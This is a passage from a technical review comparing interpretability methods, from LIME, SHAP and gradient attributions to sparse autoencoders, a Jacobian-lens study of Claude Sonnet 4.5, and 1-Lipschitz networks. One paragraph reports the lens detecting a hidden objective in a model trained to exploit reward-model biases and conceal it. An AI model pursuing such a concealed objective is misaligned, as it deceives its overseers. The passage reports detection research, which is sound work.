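Their faithfulness test is less informative. They removed a feature or concept by setting its coefficient to zero, measured how far the predicted probability fell, and checked whether removing those with higher scores caused larger falls. In a SENN that adds its terms, setting a coefficient to zero lowers the class score by exactly $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, so a concept's contribution predicts the effect of removing it by construction. The useless coefficients for $f(x)=x_1$ have the same property. Setting the second coefficient to zero would remove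 90% of the output, although changing $x_2$ would not change the output.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found a weakness in the concepts. P3 and the penalty restrict $\theta$ relative to $h$, but neither limits how fast $h$ changes with the input. Zheng et al. trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small changes to an image (at most 0.3 per pixel) that would bring its concept values close to those of a different digit without changing the predicted label.

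In one case, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9 and the coefficients hardly changed, but the concept values resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, the altered images were generally closer in concept values to an image of another digit than unaltered images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network whose concepts are distances to learned prototype images. Its coefficients are constants, so it satisfies P3 with $L=0$ and gets a perfect score on the stability measure. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still labelled the image a 2, so its explanation for that label was the image's similarity to a 0.

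The stability measure could not have revealed this problem because, for learned concepts, it divides the change in $\theta$ by the change in $h$. Large changes in the concepts therefore make the ratio smaller and the network look more stable.

Zheng and colleagues suggest training $h$ on attacked images, or adding a local Lipschitz condition on $h$ with respect to the input. If $h$ changes by at most $M$ times the change in the input, then P3 limits the change in the coefficients to $LM$ times the change in the input. A small $M$ keeps the concepts stable, and a small $LM$ keeps their coefficients stable. Because P3 allows any finite $L$, designers would have to limit both constants to guarantee a stable explanation.

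## The case for leaving the network unrestricted

All of these designs have to be in place before or during training. A hospital that wants a readable model can train one, but someone who wants to understand an existing network can't use these designs. Companies trained the most capable networks for performance, at great expense, and have little reason to retrain them in a weaker form that people can read. To find out whether a particular language model has a hidden objective, researchers have to examine that model, because an interpretable substitute might not share the objective.

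This argument for post-hoc methods doesn't depend on whether restrictions reduce accuracy, because the existing models would still need explaining even if Rudin's claim about accuracy held for every task. Di Cecco (2026) adds in *The Quadrilateral Loss* that designers of additive networks commit to additivity before training and must discard any ordinary network they already have. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) point out in *NObSP* that analysing a finished network doesn't change its performance.

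However, post-hoc explanations are reliable only if the network or its data satisfy certain conditions, which ordinary training does not ensure.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, requires only the ability to run the network. To explain the output at an input $x$, it generates many altered copies $z$, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

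$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises models that use many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

The result depends on how far from $x$ the copies extend. Take $f(x)=x^3-6x$ at $x=1$, where the true slope is −3. Suppose the weighted copies follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and there is no penalty $\Omega$. The slope of the best-fitting line is then the average of $3z^2-6$ over that distribution, which is $3\sigma^2-3$. The slope is −2.97 with $\sigma=0.1$, 0 with $\sigma=1$ and 9 with $\sigma=2$. Depending on $\sigma$, a user could conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output, has no effect or raises it. Each line is the correct fit for its neighbourhood, but LIME has no rule for choosing the neighbourhood.

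For images, LIME usually generates the copies by hiding patches, and for tables it may change columns independently. Either method can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the network's outputs on them may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the output is the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ features, which together form the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

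$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in the output when feature $i$ joins, taken over all the orders in which the features could join.

Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$, and remove a feature by setting it to 0. The four values are $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=2$, $v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=8$, so

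$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(8-0)=5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(8-2)=3.$$

The scores add up to the output, 8. The product $x_1x_2$ contributes 6, which SHAP divides equally between the two features. A reader can't tell from the scores that the features interact, because the additive function $2.5x_1+x_2$ receives the same scores at this input.

Setting a feature to 0 was an arbitrary choice. If removing $x_1$ means setting it to 1, perhaps because 1 is its average, the same calculation gives 2.5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$. The ranking has reversed, although neither the function nor the input has changed.

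In practice SHAP often averages over many replacement values from real data, and correlated features then cause a different problem. Suppose a network computes $f(x)=x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. One version of SHAP replaces each feature independently and gives all the credit to $x_1$, but it has to run the network on combinations of values that never occur. Another version replaces the missing feature with values consistent with the known one, so it gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the network ignores. Lipschitz bounds can limit how fast SHAP scores change between similar inputs, but they can't determine which version a user should choose.

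The formula also requires $2^n$ values of $v$, more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples the feature sets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression.

### Gradient methods

Saliency maps need far fewer runs of the network, but they rely on gradients, which are zero wherever the function is flat. An ensemble of decision trees is flat almost everywhere, and a neural network can be flat in places too. The function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the saliency score is 0, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

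Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the full change in the output. On $x_1+x_1x_2$ the method gives 5 and 3, the same scores as SHAP with the same baseline, so it hides the interaction in the same way. It also needs a meaningful baseline.

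Caicedo and colleagues compared integrated gradients with KernelSHAP and their own method on nine tabular datasets. They correlated each method's feature scores with how much the prediction changed when they set each feature to a baseline value. Integrated gradients came first on eight datasets and tied on the ninth, with correlations between 0.954 and 1. But the test partly favours integrated gradients by design, because that method also measures contributions relative to a baseline.

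### Measuring interactions

A gradient at one point can't reveal an interaction in a ReLU network. The usual test is whether the slope for one feature changes as another changes, but inside each linear region all slopes are constant. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, where it doesn't exist. Yet the two features interact, since the output is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

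Di Cecco measures interactions with the four-point difference that is zero for every additive function. For two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$, swap feature $i$ between them and compute

$$Q_i(x,\tilde x)=f(x)-f(\tilde x_i,x_{-i})-f(x_i,\tilde x_{-i})+f(\tilde x),$$

where $x_{-i}$ means all the features except $i$. For $x_1+x_1x_2$ with $x=(2,3)$ and $\tilde x=(0,0)$, the result is $8-0-2+0=6$, the amount that SHAP divided between the features.

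Di Cecco also proves the converse. If $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of inputs, and the features can take their values in any combination, the function must be additive. With $\tilde x$ fixed at a point $c$, $Q_i=0$ means that replacing $x_i$ with $c_i$ changes the output by an amount that depends only on $x_i$. Replacing every feature in turn changes the output from $f(x)$ to $f(c)$, so $f(x)$ is a constant plus one term for each feature.

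As a measurement, $Q$ works on any trained network and takes four runs per feature and pair of inputs. Users can use it to check whether SHAP scores obscure interactions. If $Q$ is near zero, the version of SHAP that replaces features independently recovers each feature's curve, up to a constant, even when the features are correlated.

Di Cecco also uses $Q$ during training, adding the average of $Q_i^2$ to the objective with a weight $\lambda$. This is no longer a way to examine an existing network, because it changes the network. But it allows designers to keep an ordinary dense architecture and choose how much interaction to discourage. On California house prices, a network with one hidden layer gave these results:

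| $\lambda$ | Average $Q^2$ | Test error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

The smallest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 2%. With two hidden layers, the error was 0.282 without a penalty, 0.328 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.388 for a neural additive model. On a small wine-quality dataset, penalties between 0.3 and 3 reduced the error in all ten repetitions, so some of the interactions there were probably due to overfitting.

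A large interaction in a finished network may not be one the task requires. In one run on the house-price data, latitude and longitude had the strongest interactions early in training, but the penalty reduced them more than 1,300-fold. Average occupancy had the weakest interactions, which fell only sixfold. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the correlation between a feature's early rank and its final rank averaged 0.25.

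The measure has the same difficulty with unrealistic inputs as SHAP. Two of the four points mix features from different examples, although Di Cecco says the penalty applies where there are data. Swapping the latitudes of a house in San Diego and one in San Francisco puts one house in the Pacific and the other in Nevada. All the experiments used tables with at most 13 features, and the penalty roughly tripled the computation needed for training.

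### NObSP

NObSP (Nonlinear Oblique Subspace Projections) is designed for networks not trained to be additive. It gives each feature a curve, as an additive model does, and puts whatever the curves can't account for into a residual.

The method relies on the last layer being linear, which it is in most networks. If $z$ is the list of activations just before that layer, the output is $w^{\mathsf T}z+b$. Caicedo and colleagues standardise the inputs so that 0 is each feature's average, then run the network on a set of calibration examples in two altered forms. In one, every feature except $k$ is 0, which gives a matrix of activations $Z_k$. In the other, only feature $k$ is 0, which gives $Z_{(k)}$. After centring both matrices and the predictions, they do the following for each feature:

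1. They subtract from the predictions everything that a linear combination of the columns of $Z_{(k)}$ can reproduce.
2. They do the same to $Z_k$.
3. They regress what is left of the predictions on what is left of $Z_k$.

The curve for feature $k$ is $g_k(x_k)=z_k^{\mathsf T}\beta_k$, the sum of the activations for feature $k$ alone, weighted by the regression coefficients $\beta_k$. The two subtractions prevent the method from attributing the same effect to two features.

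The subtractions can also remove too much. Suppose a network adds two features and treats them identically, and the two always have equal values in the calibration data. Then $Z_k$ and $Z_{(k)}$ are the same, the subtractions leave nothing, and both features get a flat curve. Caicedo and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique only if the two sets of activations don't overlap in this way. When they do, the method adds a small regularisation term to the regression to select one solution.

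Their main test used a sum of five known curves, one of them flat. NObSP recovered the curves with an average $R^2$ of 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. This is good evidence that NObSP works on nearly additive functions, but the test contained no interactions. If a network computes $x_1x_2$ from independent features that average 0, neither feature has an effect on average, so the curves should be flat and the residual would contain the whole function. Caicedo and colleagues found the size of the residual hard to interpret, so $Q$ would be a useful check before relying on the curves.

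NObSP's scores predicted the effect of setting features to the baseline better than KernelSHAP's on four of the nine real tabular datasets and worse on four. The heat maps from its image version did slightly worse than those from GradCAM, an established gradient method, on a test that masks the highlighted regions, averaging 0.600 against 0.614.

The image experiments also include a case where an explanation reflected how the network reached its decision but made a mistake look well supported. The network classified a picket fence as a space heater with 90% confidence. When Caicedo and colleagues looked for training images with similar NObSP contributions, the four nearest were all space heaters.

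### Sparse autoencoders

Per-feature curves are of little use for a language model because its input features are words, and a word's meaning depends on the surrounding text. Researchers therefore study the model's internal activations, but a single unit is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. An activation vector $h$ is then a sum $\sum_j a_jf_j$, where the $f_j$ are the concepts' directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero.

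A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. In its basic form it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an estimated direction, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. They have applied the method to large models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

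Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector, and gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance, but one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, found 99.9% of the directions.

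When some directions were common and others rare, as they are in practice, TopK found 43% of them and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. These vectors were constructed to satisfy the superposition hypothesis, so the method can fail even when the hypothesis is true. The bias towards common directions is a particular concern for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may appear only rarely.

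Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a Google language model, Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions in which they had fixed or limited some of the weights at random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these versions are less random than they sound. One lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at least 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results therefore don't show that learned directions are meaningless, but they do support Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion that the standard scores can't establish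 whether an autoencoder has found the network's real features. Even the causal test, which edits the activations and checks the effect, didn't distinguish the trained version from the partly random one.

Earlier work found that autoencoders are sensitive to their settings and random starting weights, generalise poorly to new tasks, and do worse than expected in practical applications. Researchers can still use them to suggest what a network represents, but even when a direction has a plausible name, they need separate evidence that the network uses it.

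### A result from inside Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, using its existing weights. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say particular words.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector that every layer reads and updates. Let $h_\ell$ be this vector after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ the vector after the last layer. The researchers computed the average Jacobian

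$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ at or after $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that the model uses to score its next word, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

In one experiment, Claude was asked to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction changed Claude's answer to "Rugby". In similar tests across several categories, 88% of these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs.

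They also computed concept vectors directly from the activations and split each into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, although it contained only 6–7% of the variance, while swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. These tests are stronger evidence than a list of plausible words would be, because they changed the model's answers.

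The lens also detected a hidden objective in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was a multiplication problem, but never for a comparison model without the objective. The researchers using the lens knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have a harder task.

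The method treats the effect of an activation as linear and similar across contexts. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the two effects cancel out in the average. The linear approximation holds for large changes only if the gradient doesn't vary too quickly, and nothing in the model's design guarantees this. The successful exchanges suggest that the approximation is adequate for the concepts tested.

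Each lens direction corresponds to one token, a word or part of a word, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. The lens can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the lens causes this. A few lens directions together also reproduce at most 10% of the variance in activations, so the lens leaves out most of what the model represents.

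### The assumptions compared

| Method | Access needed | Assumption about the function | Assumption about the representation | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | Nearly linear across the sampled neighbourhood, with realistic samples | None | The slope depends on the choice of samples |
| SHAP | Outputs and replacement values | Removing a feature has a clear meaning | None | Scores change, and rankings can reverse |
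| Gradient methods | Gradients | Differentiable, with an informative slope at the input or along the path | None | An important feature can score zero |
| Quadrilateral measure | Outputs and pairs of examples | Meaningful on inputs that mix two examples | None | It counts interactions that never arise in practice |
| NObSP | Last hidden layer and calibration data | Linear last layer, mostly separate feature effects | Features leave distinguishable activations | Effects disappear into the residual |
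| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | None | Sparse sums of directions that training can recover | Good reconstruction from the wrong directions |
| Jacobian lens | Weights and gradients | Effects nearly linear and similar across contexts | Concepts correspond to single tokens | Concepts are missing or split up |

Researchers can check some of these assumptions on a finished network by repeating LIME with several neighbourhoods, measuring interactions with $Q$, or changing an activation to see whether the output responds as predicted. It is harder to decide what removing a feature should mean, because that depends on what the user wants to know. An additive design would make the choice of baseline much less important, since changing it would only shift each feature's curve by a constant. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers can't measure how many of them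 a sparse autoencoder has found. Theorists have also proved limits on what attributions can reveal without further assumptions, so better algorithms alone may not be enough.

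## The case for restricting only how fast the output can change

Additive and self-explaining networks restrict how features combine, while post-hoc methods leave the network unchanged. A compromise is to let a network combine its inputs in any way and limit only its Lipschitz constant. Supporters hope that this milder condition makes the network's gradient a good explanation without reducing accuracy much.

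*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such networks. A main reason for building them was to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's decision.

### Enforcing the bound

The usual approach gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training. To estimate the norm with little computation, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most.

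This sets the matrix's largest stretch factor to 1, but the matrix may still shrink vectors in other directions. The gradient is a product of matrices, with at least one from each layer, so the shrinkage compounds. If every layer preserves length in one direction and halves it in another, then after 20 layers the part of the gradient in the second direction is about a millionth of its original size. The early layers then receive very little training signal from it, and the network's output may change much more slowly than its bound allows.

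An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The Björck algorithm makes a matrix nearly orthogonal by repeating the step

$$W\leftarrow \tfrac12\,W\,(3I-W^{\mathsf T}W),$$

which replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Other designs compute the orthogonal matrix from a formula. The Cayley transform takes any matrix $A$ with $A^{\mathsf T}=-A$ and returns $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, which is always orthogonal, so training can adjust $A$ freely. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), such formulas add only a limited amount to the training time.

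The activation matters too. Because ReLU can shorten a vector, many 1-Lipschitz networks use GroupSort2, which sorts the entries in pairs and so only rearranges them. The absolute value function shows the difference. Take the matrices

$$W_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which both have norm 1. The first maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, GroupSort2 sorts this into $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second returns $|x|$. With ReLU in place of GroupSort2, and both entries of $W_2$ positive, the same network returns only $|x|/2$.

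### What these networks can compute

A 1-Lipschitz network can't closely approximate $x^2$ between −1 and 1, because the slope of that function reaches 2. It is more useful to ask whether a design can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Earlier theorists proved that feedforward networks with GroupSort can. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove the same for residual networks, which have skip connections.

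Because an ordinary skip connection can add 1 to a layer's constant, Murari and colleagues use layers of the form

$$\Phi(x)=x-\tau\,W^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

Inside one linear region, the derivative of this layer is $I-\tau W^{\mathsf T}DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. With a single input, $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which has slope 1 for negative inputs and −1 for positive ones, so ReLU causes no loss of slope.

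Their first theorem states that these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as desired, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. One of their proofs checks two properties. The networks must be able to take any two values at any two points, provided that the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. The maximum and the minimum of any two of the networks must also belong to the family. A single residual layer supplies the second property. With $W=(-1,\,1)/\sqrt2$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, it maps a pair $(p,q)$ to

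$$\big(p+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p),\;q-\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)\big)=\big(\max(p,q),\;\min(p,q)\big).$$

So this residual layer sorts a pair, as GroupSort2 does.

The first theorem lets width and depth grow without limit. It also doesn't bound the norm of the initial linear map, so a designer would need another way to keep the whole network 1-Lipschitz. A second theorem fixes the number of hidden units and places norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers. Every layer then satisfies a simple constraint that standard training software can handle. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find a good approximation.

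For classifiers, a limit on the Lipschitz constant excludes even less, because rescaling the scores doesn't change any decisions. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that for almost any boundary between two classes, there is a 1-Lipschitz function that reproduces it and has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. This function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

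They also tested this experimentally. One 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, and another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with random labels. These networks can fit complicated boundaries, which is good for accuracy but means that the Lipschitz constant alone does not force a network to learn anything simple.

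### A loss based on optimal transport

The strongest claims about interpretability concern 1-Lipschitz networks with a particular training objective. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, call them optimal transport neural networks, or OTNNs. For two classes with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, the network gives each input a score $f(x)$ and predicts the sign of the score. Training minimises the hKR loss, short for hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein:

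$$\mathcal L(f)=\underset{y=-1}{\mathbb E}[f(x)]-\underset{y=1}{\mathbb E}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;m-y f(x))\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the negative class, and the second subtracts the average score of the positive class. Together they reward a network for separating the two averages. Without a limit on the slope, there would be no best network, since multiplying $f$ by 10 would multiply the separation by 10.

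For 1-Lipschitz functions, the largest possible separation equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes. This is the smallest average distance that the examples of one class would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The pairing of starting points with destinations that achieves this minimum is the optimal transport plan.

The third term, the hinge, has weight $\lambda$ and penalizes every example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$. It is necessary because adding a constant to $f$ leaves the first two terms unchanged, so they can't determine where the boundary should be. Even the best choice of constant may not fix this. Béthune and colleagues construct pairs of non-overlapping classes for which a network trained on the first two terms alone does little better than guessing.

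In a simple case, positive examples have $x_1=3$, negative examples have $x_1=-1$, and the second feature, $x_2$, varies in the same way in both classes. The optimal transport plan moves every positive example 4 units along $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. Every function $x_1-c$ achieves the maximum separation of 4. With a margin of 2, the hinge term is zero only if $c=1$, so training should find $f(x)=x_1-1$.

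### From adversarial example to counterfactual explanation

Serrurier and colleagues prove two propositions about a network that minimises this loss exactly:

1. For almost every example $x$, the transport plan pairs it with $x-t\,\nabla f(x)$ for some number $t$, which is positive or zero for the positive class and negative or zero for the other.
2. If there is a gap between the classes and the margin is small enough relative to it, the point $x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$ lies on the decision boundary.

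Both propositions follow from one property of the optimum. If the plan pairs a positive example $x$ with a negative example $z$, their scores differ by exactly $\|x-z\|$, the most that a 1-Lipschitz function allows. The score therefore falls at a rate of exactly 1 along the straight line from $x$ to $z$. Since the gradient can't be longer than 1, it must lie along that line, which gives the first proposition. The score starts at $f(x)\ge0$ and ends at $f(z)\le0$, so it reaches zero after a distance of $f(x)$, which gives the second. No closer point can be on the boundary, because the score can't fall any faster.

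In the example, the input $(3,5)$ has a score of 2 and a gradient of $(1,0)$. Moving 2 units against the gradient leads to $(1,5)$, which is on the boundary. Moving 4 units leads to $(-1,5)$, the paired example of the other class.

The point $x-f(x)\nabla f(x)$ is therefore the nearest adversarial example. In an ordinary network, the change that leads to such a point often looks like faint noise, and a person can learn nothing about the classes from it. At the hKR optimum, the same change is the first part of a route to a real example of the other class, so Serrurier and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the input would have to differ for the network to classify it differently. The saliency map shows how much each pixel changes along the route.

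However, the route is a straight line in the space of pixel values, so following it fades one image into another, and the images along the way may not look like photographs. The plan also minimises the average distance over the whole dataset, so the paired example isn't always the closest member of the other class. And a trained network only approximates the optimum.

The pictures fit the theory best on simple data. Following the gradient turns a handwritten 0 into a 5 and adds or removes a smile or a moustache in photographs of faces. For the faces, Serrurier and colleagues moved between 5 and 20 times as far as the theory requires to reach the boundary. They report that the method doesn't give meaningful counterfactuals on ImageNet, perhaps because the network would have to learn a transport plan for every pair of the 1,000 classes.

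### Evidence for clearer saliency maps

Serrurier and colleagues compared OTNNs with unrestricted networks that had the same number of layers and units. They measured fidelity by replacing random fifths of each image with noise and correlating the fall in the score with the total attribution of the pixels they had replaced. To measure instability, they took small random changes to an image and calculated how far the ranking of its pixels changed, with 0 meaning no change. For saliency maps, the results were as follows:

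| Dataset | Fidelity, OTNN | Fidelity, unrestricted | Instability, OTNN | Instability, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (faces, moustache label) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The OTNN is better in every row, though only slightly for fidelity on cats and dogs. Its saliency maps also had higher fidelity than any of the five attribution methods on the unrestricted networks. But a correlation of 0.24 is low. Another test adds the most important pixels to a blank image and measures how much the score rises. On the faces, saliency came last of six methods on this test for both kinds of network.

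The fidelity scores on ImageNet conflict with the idea that the gradient of an OTNN is already smooth. The plain gradient has a fidelity of 0.240, while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an input, has 0.001. Serrurier and colleagues report that the two methods give almost the same map for OTNNs. They base this on the Euclidean distance between the maps, which gets smaller whenever a network's outputs do unless the maps are first put on a common scale. On ImageNet the distance was nearly the same for the OTNN and the unrestricted network, at $3.7\times10^{-8}$ and $4.3\times10^{-8}$.

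The most striking result is a comparison with people. In the ClickMe dataset, participants marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that mattered for recognising the object. The alignment score is the rank correlation between a network's saliency maps and these marks, divided by the typical agreement between people:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 85.8 | 0.15 |
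| ResNet50 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 trained to match people's marks | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| OTNN | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| Larger OTNN | 70.0 | 0.57 |

The OTNNs scored higher than each of the more than 100 other networks compared, including one trained for alignment. Serrurier and colleagues conclude that OTNNs rely less on accidental correlations in the data. They may be right, but the score measures agreement with people, not faithfulness to the network. A saliency map could also score well because it is smooth and highlights the middle of the photograph, where the object usually is.

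An earlier study also supports using 1-Lipschitz networks. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained several copies of a network, each on data with a different part left out. They then compared two copies' explanations of the same image, which only one copy had seen in training. Their first measure, MeGe, is high if the explanations are similar when both copies classify the image correctly. The second, ReCo, is high if the explanations differ more when only one copy is right than when both are right. 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher on both measures than ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

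### Whether the constant explains the clearer maps

The Lipschitz constant can't be the whole explanation. Dividing an unrestricted network's output by its constant $L$ makes the network 1-Lipschitz and also divides every gradient by $L$. The gradients keep their directions, so each saliency map looks exactly the same once its brightness is normalized.

Dividing a network's output by a positive number would also leave most of the scores above unchanged. Fidelity is a correlation, and instability and alignment depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so the division affects none of the three. Dividing the output of the unrestricted ResNet50 by its Lipschitz constant would make it a 1-Lipschitz network, and its alignment would still be 0.33.

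Return to the example with two features, and add a ripple to the good classifier:

$$g(x)=x_1-1+0.1\sin(100x_2).$$

This function classifies every example correctly. Its gradient at $(3,0)$ is $(1,10)$, so the saliency map makes $x_2$ look ten times as important as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has nothing to do with the class. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$, and dividing $g$ by it gives a 1-Lipschitz function $f$ with the same misleading map. The score $f(x)$ at $(3,0)$ is only 0.199, and subtracting $f(x)\nabla f(x)$ leads to about $(2.98,-0.20)$, which is far from the boundary.

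The difference appears when training combines the limit with a suitable loss, such as the hKR loss. The smooth function $x_1-1$ separates the average scores by 4, while the rescaled function with the ripple separates them by only 0.4, because the limit on its slope applies to the ripple too. Training therefore favours the smooth function. Without the limit, both functions separate the averages by 4, so the first two terms of the loss do not favour removing the ripple.

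The hKR loss isn't the only one with this effect. Béthune and colleagues study cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with a temperature $\tau$ that multiplies the score:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

Most software sets $\tau$ to 1, which gives the smooth function in the example an average loss of 0.127 and the rescaled function with the ripple 0.599, so training again favours the smooth one. At $\tau=100$, both losses are practically zero, and training no longer favours either function. Raising $\tau$ has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction can behave in training like an unrestricted one.

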